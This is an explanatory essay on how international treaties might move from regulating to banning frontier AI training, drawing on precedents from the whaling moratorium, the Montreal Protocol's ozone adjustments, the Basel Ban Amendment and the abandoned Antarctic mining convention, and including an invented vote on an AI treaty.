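# From regulation to prohibition in international agreements on frontier AI

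## What changes when an agreement bans instead of limits

Governments that want to jointly restrain a dangerous or damaging technology usually write a treaty, which can either limit the activity or forbid it. Several well-known bans grew out of limits or replaced them. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed both kinds of agreement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Some proposals would license and inspect the training of such models. Others would forbid training above a certain size, mostly out of fear of superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability across most kinds of intellectual work and which its makers might be unable to control.

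As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier AI, so the regulatory framework that a ban would replace is still only a proposal. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed existing international efforts in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and noted that many rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The Council of Europe concluded a treaty on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap training.

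### Regulation, prohibition and moratorium

Regulation allows an activity to continue within limits or under conditions. A prohibition, or ban, forbids the activity, apart from listed exceptions. A moratorium is a ban meant to last for a set time or until a stated condition is met. Arms-control writers sometimes use "moratorium" more loosely. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) defines it as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, which the state can presumably end as freely as it began it.

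The international rule on commercial whaling fits all three definitions. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set up a commission with the power to fix catch limits in an annex called the Schedule. In 1982 the commission used this ordinary power to adopt *Amendments to the Schedule*, which provides that catch limits for commercial whaling of every stock "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts. This is a quota in form, but it works as a prohibition because it allows no catch. It is also a moratorium, because the same paragraph promised a review, with a full assessment by 1990 at the latest. The United States fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, calls it "a temporary ban" on its page *International Whaling Commission* and says it is still in place.

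A ban can have the same legal form as a limit, with the number set to zero. Much of the difference between them is the default, because under a ban the people who want the activity back have to persuade the others. The whaling commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit. Before 1982, opponents of whaling had to find that majority to lower the catch. Since then, supporters have had to find it to raise the catch above zero, and they never have.

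### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. Delegates negotiate a text and adopt it with the consent of every participating state or, at an international conference, by a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. (Some forums work by consensus, which lets any state block a decision by objecting.) Governments then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, or formal acceptance, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. The state agrees only to continue the process and, in the meantime, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The time between signing and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The treaty enters into force on the terms set out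 in its text, often after a certain number of ratifications, and then binds its parties, the states that have accepted it.

Under the Vienna Convention, a ban adopted by treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it. A treaty rule can eventually become customary law that binds outside states too, but custom forms too slowly to be a good way to govern a technology that changes from month to month.

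The International Court of Justice (1986) applied the principle to weapons in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively. The court held the complaint irrelevant, because international law contains no limits on a sovereign state's armaments "other than such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned". By the same reasoning, a government that has accepted no limit on large AI training runs would presumably break no international limit by carrying them out.

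A move from regulation to prohibition normally needs new consent from the states whose conduct it would stop. This is true even of the International Whaling Commission, which can change its catch limits by vote, because the whaling convention lets a member escape a new limit by objecting in time. Norway objected to the catch limit of zero. By the time of the commission's *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), three earlier resolutions had called on Norway to stop whaling, and Norway had just raised its own quota again. Norway was a hold-out, meaning a state able to do the restricted thing that stays outside a treaty or refuses a new rule.

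### Frontier AI and the compute that trains it

The kind of AI model behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the automated process that adjusts the weights using huge amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. It is a quantity and not a speed; engineers write the speed of a chip as FLOP per second. The two are connected by simple multiplication:

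training compute ≈ number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can realistically sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, sixteen would need about five years, and a thousand would need about a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic shorten these times, but finishing a very large training run quickly still requires a great many chips working together.

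Compute matters to rule-makers because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, an observed trend that researchers call a scaling law. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe compute as an initial filter for finding models that may be dangerous. Compute is also convenient to govern because chips are physical objects and a handful of firms make the best ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a scheme on this basis, a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs beyond a critical size.

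*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for targeting training, even though the harm comes from a model's use, because training takes far more hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to watch even small clusters. Barnett concedes that this sharp contrast depends on current methods. Models that gain ability by running for longer already reduce it somewhat.

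Most proposals rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. That rule can be a regulation or a ban. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties, but the training is lawful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) leaves training below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibits anything larger. Changing a threshold can therefore make a regulated training run prohibited or unrestricted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that raising the limit far enough effectively ends the agreement, whatever its text still provides.

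### Five choices that fix how strict a ban is

Because the label "ban" is so imprecise, it is more useful to ask what a given ban forbids, where it draws the line, what exceptions it allows, how long it lasts and whom it binds.

A ban can cover developing a thing, possessing it or using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left governments free to make and store them. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* lists the elements of fuller bans, which prohibit research, development, testing, production and stockpiling, and require states to destroy existing stocks. For AI, the corresponding acts are training a model, keeping a copy of its weights and running it. A ban on possession would be very hard to verify. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no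 state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. This is a strong reason to forbid training new models but leave existing ones in use, provided that none of them is yet dangerous enough to need controls of its own.

A total ban needs only a description of the prohibited act, but a ban above a threshold also needs a number. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The choice matters politically because it determines whether a ban covers what companies already do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is behind the Scher draft and firmly advocates a halt, reports in its *Summary* of the draft that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore forbid companies to repeat what they have already done many times, while a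 ban at 10²⁷ would stop only the next step. Finke observes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a fixed threshold, which is why the Scher draft also restricts some research.

Large exceptions can make a ban look much like a quota. The zero catch limit on whaling covers only commercial whaling; separate rules apply to whaling for scientific research and subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples. Japan took hundreds of whales in most years under research permits until it left the convention in 2019. The Scher draft also has an exception, for specialised training runs such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Much would depend on who decides which runs qualify.

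A ban can be permanent, expire on a fixed date or last until the parties agree that some condition has been met. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens a restriction when it is met. A ban's intended duration is a weak guide to its actual one, as the whaling review shows. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they expect may take decades. This makes it a moratorium by the definitions above, but for a company whose business is training frontier models, the effect might be the same as that of a permanent ban.

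Norway's whaling weakened the whaling ban without destroying it, because the ban still protected the whales that Norway did not kill. A ban on superintelligence would be more fragile if, as the technology's critics fear, a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. It would then delay the danger only for roughly as long as the most capable non-member needed to catch up with the members. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing on others, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Such estimates date quickly, although Finke still put the American lead over China at around seven months in 2026. A strict ban that leaves out leading developers may therefore achieve less than a milder one that includes them.

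### Four routes from limits to bans

No treaty on AI training exists, so evidence on how governments move from limits to bans has to come from other fields. The parties to the ozone treaties kept tightening their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals until many of those limits reached zero. Governments finished negotiating a treaty to regulate mining in Antarctica, but abandoned it before it entered into force and agreed to ban mining instead. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines were blocked in a forum where every state had a veto, so they left and wrote their own treaty. Rival powers, especially the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give up certain weapons they held.

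## Tightening limits to zero inside an existing treaty

Governments that already limit an activity by treaty can sometimes forbid it by changing a rule in that treaty instead of writing a new one. They keep the existing members, meetings and secretariat. How many states the new rule binds depends largely on the procedure. An amendment, or change to the treaty's text, normally binds only the parties that ratify it. Some treaties let a large majority change a rule, which then binds every party that does not object within a few months. A few treaties also allow an adjustment, a change to existing limits that binds every party without new ratification, including those that voted against it.

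### Amendment by ratification: hazardous waste

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provide default rules for amending a treaty that has none of its own. Whoever proposes an amendment must notify every party, and every party may help to negotiate it and decide on it. If a party rejects the amendment, the old text continues to govern its relations with the parties that accepted the new one. Article 41 also lets two or more parties change the rules among themselves, if the treaty does not forbid this and the change neither reduces the other parties' rights nor defeats the treaty's purpose. Willing states can therefore turn a limit into a ban for themselves fairly easily, but the states that most want to continue the activity can do so under the old limit.

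The Basel Convention of 1989 regulates international trade in hazardous waste, mainly by requiring the importing state's informed consent. In September 1995 its parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which bans members of the European Union, members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and Liechtenstein from exporting hazardous waste to countries outside this group. The amendment entered into force on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years later.

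Part of the delay came from a dispute over how many acceptances an amendment needed. The convention required acceptance by three-quarters of the parties but did not make clear which parties to count. *Ban Amendment*, by the campaign group Basel Action Network, describes a contest between a "fixed time" reading, which counted the parties of 1995, and a "current time" reading, which counted the growing membership. There were 87 parties in 1995 and 187 in 2019, according to the convention secretariat's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent waste dumping* (2019). The fixed reading therefore required 66 acceptances, while the current reading would have required 141 by 2019.

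After a diplomatic effort led by Indonesia and Switzerland, the parties chose the fixed reading at their tenth meeting. In their decision, which appears in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, they added that this choice did not oblige any party to ratify. Croatia supplied the last necessary acceptance in September 2019. It was the 97th country to ratify, according to Digital Watch's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law*, so the amendment would still have been 44 ratifications short under the current reading.

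The resulting ban has large gaps. It binds only the parties that consented to it, as the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms, and in 2019 large economies including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia had not consented. The years of waiting still had some effect. Many rich parties banned the exports under their own laws before the amendment entered into force, and many developing countries used their existing right to ban the imports.

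### Majority vote with a right to object: whaling and radioactive waste

The whaling commission can act much faster, because its catch limits need no ratification. Article V of the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) sets out the procedure. Once three-quarters of the members voting have adopted a change, the commission notifies every government. If none objects within 90 days, the change takes effect for all. A single objection delays it for everyone by another 90 days, during which other governments may also object. An objection late in that period gives the rest 30 more days. The change then binds every government that has not objected. The extra time presumably reassures whaling nations that they will not be bound by a restriction that a competitor has just escaped.

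The commission adopted the moratorium on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Abstentions did not count, so supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and had one to spare. If the five abstainers had voted against, the share in favour would have fallen from 78% to 68% and the proposal would have failed. All seven opponents had whaling industries: Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil.

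A country that voted against the ban was still bound by it unless it lodged an objection in time. Only Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so, according to the treaty record *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983, and Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. The objections of Norway and Russia still stand. Iceland did not object in 1982, but according to NOAA Fisheries, Iceland now hunts whales under a reservation, which is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude a particular rule.

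Japan withdrew its objection under pressure from outside the treaty. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that the United States had threatened to end Japanese access to fishing grounds in American waters. Japan still hunted whales under research permits, which each government issues on its own conditions, and killed 17,637 whales this way between 1987 and 2019.

Even so, the ban seems to have reduced the catch a great deal. In the 1985/86 season Japan alone killed 5,519 whales. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign document, puts the combined total for Japan, Norway and Iceland from 1986 to August 2024 at more than 44,000, or somewhat over 1,100 a year. The ban has also been hard to reverse. In 2006, according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer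 necessary". Resuming commercial whaling would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

A similar procedure produced a more complete ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea. The London Convention of 1972, which regulates dumping, at first prohibited it only for high-level radioactive waste. A voluntary moratorium covered low-level waste from 1983. In November 1993 the parties voted to make the ban legally binding for all radioactive waste. Britain, France, Belgium, China and Russia abstained, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans* reported that each party then had 100 days to opt out.

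Of those five, only Russia opted out. The legal database i-law dates Russia's declaration to 18 February 1994, two days before the ban took effect. Russia had dumped about 900 tons of low-level waste in the Sea of Japan the previous October, and insisted that it needed to continue dumping until 1996. It later accepted the ban, and the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International reported that all 81 parties were then committed to it. According to the shipping site Maritime Cyprus, no party has been reported deliberately dumping radioactive waste since the ban began.

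The other abstainers had less reason to resist. The Independent pointed out at the time that separate regional agreements already barred Britain, France and Belgium from dumping for 15 years, so opting out would have made them unpopular for no immediate gain. A right to object does little to weaken a ban if nearly everyone has already stopped the banned activity. Several countries were still whaling when that ban was adopted, and the right to object let the most determined ones continue. A treaty on AI training with the same procedure would probably lose the states with the most ambitious developers, and a ban would need those states most.

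### How the ozone limits reached zero

The ozone treaties avoided this problem for the chemicals they first covered, because a decision to tighten those limits binds every party. In 1985 governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, a part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. It was a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements. The parties promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but the convention did not limit any chemical.

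The first limits came in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty attached to an earlier one. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each party had to hold its consumption of CFCs, defined as production plus imports minus exports, at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The protocol set similar limits on production. For halons it required only a freeze. The *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (UN Environment Programme, Ozone Secretariat, 2003) reproduces the original text.

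This was regulation, since half of the old consumption would have remained lawful even after the last step. But the text already pointed towards a ban. Its preamble named the elimination of these chemicals as the ultimate objective, and the 50% cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

The parties then tightened the CFC limits twice by adjustment, in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The dates below are when each ceiling was to begin.

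| Ceiling on CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level | Original text, 1987 | Adjustment of 1990 | Adjustment of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Within about five years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol went from agreeing to halve CFC consumption by 1998 to agreeing to end it by 1996. For halons, they first agreed to a freeze, then to a phase-out by 2000, and then to a phase-out by 1994. The 1990 adjustment took legal effect about eight months after the meeting that adopted it, and the 1992 adjustment after about ten months.

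The protocol allowed exceptions to the zero limit. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Producers elsewhere could keep making a limited amount to supply them, at first up to 15% of their 1986 output. That production also had to end by 2010 under adjustments agreed in 1999.

### Article 2(9), step by step

Article 2(9) of the protocol lets the parties make these adjustments, but they must base them on reviews held under Article 6. That article calls for a review of the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. A government that wants a lower limit therefore needs evidence that the limit is both necessary and practicable. An OECD review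 of the protocol lists this close link between science, technology and economics among the protocol's main innovations, along with the procedure for progressive tightening.

The secretariat must then send the proposed adjustment to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. This gives governments time to consult their industries and form alliances, and prevents a majority from surprising an absent or unprepared minority.

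At the meeting the parties must first try to reach consensus, and they may vote only if every effort fails. Under the 1987 rule a proposal needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Heavy users could therefore block a cut if they together accounted for more than half of consumption, no matter how many small consumers supported it.

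The parties rewrote this rule in 1990, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints both versions. The new one keeps the two-thirds requirement but replaces the consumption test with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries that benefit from the ten-year delay and one among all other parties. This shifted power from the heaviest users to developing countries, whose low consumption had counted for little under the old test. The parties had to make this change by amendment, because Article 2(9) allows them to adjust the limits on chemicals but not the voting rule.

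An adopted adjustment binds all parties. It enters into force six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties, unless the decision sets another date. The protocol contains no right to object to an adjustment, and Article 18 forbids reservations, so a state that loses the vote can avoid the cut only by leaving the treaty. This probably affects negotiations even when nobody calls a vote, because a government that knows it could lose has a reason to bargain for a later date or an exemption, whereas under a consensus rule it could simply refuse.

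### Why new chemicals still needed an amendment

Article 2(9) applies only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists, which contained eight in 1987. To add another, the parties must use the amendment procedure of the 1985 convention, and the addition binds only those that ratify it. The 1990 amendment added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and more CFCs. Later amendments added other groups, most recently hydrofluorocarbons in 2016.

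The two procedures differed greatly in how many parties they bound. The tighter CFC limits of 1992 bound every party from September 1993. Only 65 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment by the end of July 1993, three years after its adoption. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of *Decisions* on ratification shows that the parties were still discussing acceptance of the 2016 amendment at their 37th meeting.

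The distinction was probably drawn to secure states' consent. A state that joined in 1987 knew it was giving the other parties power over eight named chemicals, and could estimate the cost of losing them. If the parties could have added any chemical by vote, industries that nobody had yet discussed would have been exposed, and many governments would probably have refused to ratify the treaty.

The parties could still use the procedures in sequence, as they did for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The 1992 amendment listed it with a mild limit, a freeze at the 1991 level from 1995. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from 1995, set 2010 as the date for reaching zero. In 1997 the parties moved that date to 2005, with an exemption for critical uses. Developing countries had until 2015. The parties therefore had to go through the slow process of ratification only once, to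 accept that the chemical was subject to control.

### Why the parties were willing to use the procedure

A procedure for reaching zero is useful only if enough governments want to get there. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains the Montreal Protocol's success by comparing it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. In Barrett's view, Kyoto failed to secure participation, compliance or deep cuts. Part of the difference lies in the problems themselves. Ozone loss threatened every country, largely through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made them were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost.

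Substitutes seem to best explain why the limits went to zero, and so quickly. In 1992, only two years after first agreeing to end CFCs, the parties brought the end date forward by four years. This would have been much harder to impose on an industry that had nothing else to sell.

Barrett's main explanation for why so many countries joined is the protocol's limits on trade with non-parties. Cheap substitutes do not explain it, because a country outside the treaty could still have enjoyed the protected ozone layer while selling CFCs to everyone else. The 1987 text required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to ban imports of products containing them. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its own consumption, so those exports counted toward its limit.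 The parties could exempt an outside state that proved it was following the protocol's limits.

Barrett argues that this threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the parties by preventing production from moving to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, they never had to carry it out. The protocol also allowed for a ban on goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this ban unworkable, and the parties never adopted it.

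The Basel Convention suggests that a trade clause is not enough. Shepherd (2014) points out in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that the convention also restricts trade with non-parties. Yet its Ban Amendment took 24 years to enter into force. A country that rejected the amendment remained a party to the convention, so it kept its trading rights. A trade clause puts pressure on states that reject a ban only if it applies to them as well as to states outside the treaty. Barrett also warns that trade penalties become less credible as they become more severe, and that using them to enforce an agreement that others consider unfair could start a trade war.

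The 1990 amendment also rewarded developing countries by creating a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover their compliance costs. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. The London meeting that created the fund also adopted the first date for ending CFCs and gave developing countries their separate majority in votes. These decisions look like a package, although the texts alone cannot prove a bargain. Compensation was feasible partly because the costs were limited. The preamble in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) describes the amount of money needed as "predictable".

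Exemptions for essential uses probably also helped. The 1990 adjustment allowed them for halons but not for CFCs. When the parties brought the end of CFCs forward to 1996, they added an exemption for uses they agreed were essential. Countries can accept an earlier date more easily if they can still request a substance they cannot yet replace. Under the protocol, the parties decide together which uses qualify, whereas in whaling each government issues its own research permits. This may be why the CFC exemption stayed limited while scientific permits became a way to continue whaling.

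All these causes operated at once in one treaty, so nobody can measure the effect of each. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", but adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. According to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page, Barrett and co-authors were still recommending narrow, binding climate agreements on the Montreal model in January 2024.

Frontier AI lacks the most helpful of these conditions. A company forbidden to train larger models could still sell access to its existing ones or build specialised systems, but these would probably not replace the income it expected from the next frontier model. Compensation would also be harder to calculate, because nobody knows what the forgone models would have been worth. The trade clause might transfer better, because AI chips, like CFCs, are physical goods that governments can stop at a border. But customs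 officers could not tell whether a forbidden model had produced a given output, just as they could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs.

### An invented vote on AI training

Suppose that an AI treaty has 60 parties, of which 10 have large data centres and 50 do not. The treaty already sets a compute threshold, above which training is unlawful, and the parties consider an adjustment that would lower it far enough to prohibit all frontier training. The treaty copies the post-1990 ozone rule, with the countries that have large data centres as one group and all others as the second. If everyone votes, the proposal needs:

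- at least 40 of the 60 votes overall, which is two-thirds;
- at least 6 of the 10 votes among countries with large data centres;
- at least 26 of the 50 votes among the others.

Now suppose that 45 parties vote in favour, including 4 of the 10 with large data centres. That is 75% of all parties, well above two-thirds, and 82% of the countries without large data centres (41 of 50). The proposal still fails, because 4 of 10 is not a majority. It would fail even with 55 votes, if they came from all 50 countries without large data centres and 5 of the 10 that have them. Yet a proposal could pass with only 40 votes, if 6 came from the countries with large data centres and 34 from the rest.

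Abstentions can change the result because the ozone treaties' rules of procedure do not count an abstaining party as voting. If 3 of the 6 opponents with large data centres abstained, their group would vote 4 to 3 in favour. The overall vote would be 45 of 57 in favour, so the ban would pass and bind all 60 parties, including the 3 remaining opponents and the 3 abstainers in that group. A government under pressure from both its AI companies and its allies might prefer to let a ban pass by abstaining rather than vote for it.

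An AI version of the original ozone rule might require supporters to represent at least half of the parties' total AI computing capacity. A country with 55% of that capacity could then block any adjustment, even if the other 59 parties agreed. Under the group rule, by contrast, that country has one vote among ten and needs four allies in its group to block a proposal.

### What a first AI treaty would need

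Governments that want the option of tightening AI limits to zero would have to build it into the first binding agreement on frontier training. The treaty would need to place its compute threshold in a list of adjustable limits and state that the parties may lower it until no frontier training is lawful. Its stated purpose should allow for that result. The ozone protocol named elimination as its goal from the start. The whaling convention aimed at the "orderly development of the whaling industry" and required the commission to consider the industry's interests, which let whaling nations argue that a permanent ban was outside its purpose.

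The treaty would also need a broad list of adjustable limits. If it covered only training compute, lowering the threshold would not stop developers from making models more capable in other ways, such as by running them for longer, and the parties would need an amendment to cover those methods. Negotiators could include such methods from the beginning, with limits loose enough to affect nobody at first, as the ozone parties did when they listed methyl bromide with only a freeze.

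The Montreal Protocol's timetable would be too slow for frontier AI, because models can change a great deal before a new limit takes effect. The protocol requires six months' notice of a proposal, and the first two CFC adjustments then took eight to ten months to enter into force. That makes 14 to 16 months, not counting the expert review. An AI treaty could use a standing panel that reports several times a year and notice periods of weeks, though shorter notice would give governments less time to examine a proposal that might close part of a major industry.

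The voting rule would have to define its groups of countries. The Montreal Protocol separates developing countries partly by their consumption of controlled substances per person, which governments report every year. An AI treaty would need a comparable measure of data-centre capacity and a rule for moving a country to the other group as it builds more. The treaty would also have to make adjustments binding on every party, exclude objections and reservations, and let the parties jointly decide which training runs, if any, are exempt. If negotiators wanted trade limits or compensation to support a later ban, they should include them in the first text, because adding them later would require ratification. Any condition for entry into force would also belong in the first text. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations representing two-thirds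 of world consumption. An AI treaty could require a share of the world's AI computing capacity, so that it would not take effect without the countries where the main developers are based.

The greatest difficulty is that governments can see that such a clause might lead to a ban. A legislature that ratified the treaty would be approving that ban in advance, without knowing its date or terms. In 1987 the large consumers of CFCs accepted this kind of clause with a consumption test that protected them, and countries with large data centres would surely ask for some protection too. They might accept a rule that a majority of their group must approve any tightening. Giving each of them a veto would make the treaty easier for them to sign, but any one of them could then prevent the limit from ever reaching zero.

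## Replacing a finished regulatory treaty with a ban on Antarctic mining

An ozone-style adjustment works only once a regulatory treaty is in force. In 1988, governments finished writing a treaty to regulate Antarctic mining, but they dropped it before any state had ratified it and adopted a ban in 1991. This is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, because a ban on training would also have to replace rules that have been written but are not in force. The main difference is that nobody was mining Antarctica, whereas companies already train frontier models and sell access to them.

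### Why governments wrote a mining treaty

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Other states do not recognise these claims, and the United States and the Soviet Union reserved the right to make their own. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the dispute and devoted the continent to peaceful purposes. Its Consultative Parties are the twelve original signatories and other states that do substantial research there. They make decisions by consensus, so each has a veto.

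The 1959 negotiators left minerals out because they thought the question premature. By 1970 companies were asking about prospecting in the surrounding ocean, according to the treaty handbook *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. The Consultative Parties later urged everyone to refrain from exploration and mining while the Parties worked towards agreed rules. After six years of negotiation, they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) in Wellington on 2 June 1988. Its supporters saw it as a precaution rather than a way to speed up mining, as the geopolitics scholar Klaus Dodds explains in *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary* (2021).

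### How CRAMRA would have worked

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) prohibited all mining outside its own procedure. Within that procedure, a company sponsored by a member state would have gone through five stages:

1. The company could prospect, using surveys and shallow drilling, without a permit. Its sponsor had to notify a new Commission nine months ahead, and prospecting gave the company no right to what it found.
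2. A state could then ask the Commission to open an area for a particular mineral. Scientific advisers and a meeting of all parties would consider the request, but the Commission could open the area only by consensus.
3. A Regulatory Committee for that area, normally with ten members, would divide it into blocks and set general requirements.
4. The company could apply to explore a block. The committee had to approve a detailed scheme covering both exploration and later mining.
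5. Before production, the company needed a second permit. The committee would check whether its plans, or knowledge of the environmental effects, had changed.

Each committee would have had ten members, four with territorial claims and six without, and the six would have included the United States and the Soviet Union. Approving a scheme would have required two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. If all ten voted, that meant seven votes, with at least three from claimants and four from the others. Two claimants, or three of the other members, could therefore have blocked a mine.

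The convention's environmental tests were strict. No activity could begin until the responsible body judged that it would not significantly harm air, water, climate or wildlife populations, and that the operator could work safely and respond to accidents. Companies also could not apply to explore until a separate agreement on liability for damage was in force, and the Commission had to adopt that agreement by consensus. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, concluded that the convention neither promoted nor prohibited mining, but that starting a mine under it would be difficult.

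### Nine states with a veto

CRAMRA needed ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that took part in the final negotiating session, including every state required to form a committee for any part of Antarctica. All seven states with territorial claims had to ratify, because each had a guaranteed seat on the committee for the area it claimed. The United States and the Soviet Union also had to ratify, because they had seats on every committee.

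The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that at least seven of the remaining eleven states would also have to join. Any one of the first nine could therefore prevent the convention from entering into force, as could any five of the other eleven together. The rule ensured that nobody would regulate mining in an area against the will of the state claiming it. It also meant that one of the nine governments could undo six years of work by changing its mind.

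### The reversal, 1989 to 1991

Campaigners had opposed the mining talks for a decade. The environmental lawyer James Barnes obtained a secret early draft and circulated it, according to *World Park Antarctica*, an account of the campaign by the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC). Barnes founded ASOC in 1978 to unite the groups that objected. Greenpeace opened an Antarctic base in 1987. A petition by ASOC and the Cousteau Society gathered 1.5 million signatures in less than a year.

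Two accidents then made the risk of oil spills much easier to picture. In February 1989 an Argentine ship, the Bahia Paraiso, ran aground off an Antarctic island and leaked fuel. In March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska.

On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, Australia's prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign CRAMRA and would seek a ban on mining instead. Hawke acted against the advice of officials and under pressure from the opposition leader, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016). Dodds adds that Green candidates had just won seats in Tasmania. Environmentalists opposed CRAMRA because it permitted mining, but Dodds notes that Australia's mining industry disliked it too, since strict rules in Antarctica might set a precedent elsewhere.

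France joined Australia's refusal in August, reportedly under the influence of the explorer Jacques Cousteau. This did not immediately persuade the other states. The depositary's record, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, shows that China signed in June 1989 and Japan on 22 November, three days before the deadline. Nineteen states signed, but none ratified, and the convention could not enter into force without Australia and France.

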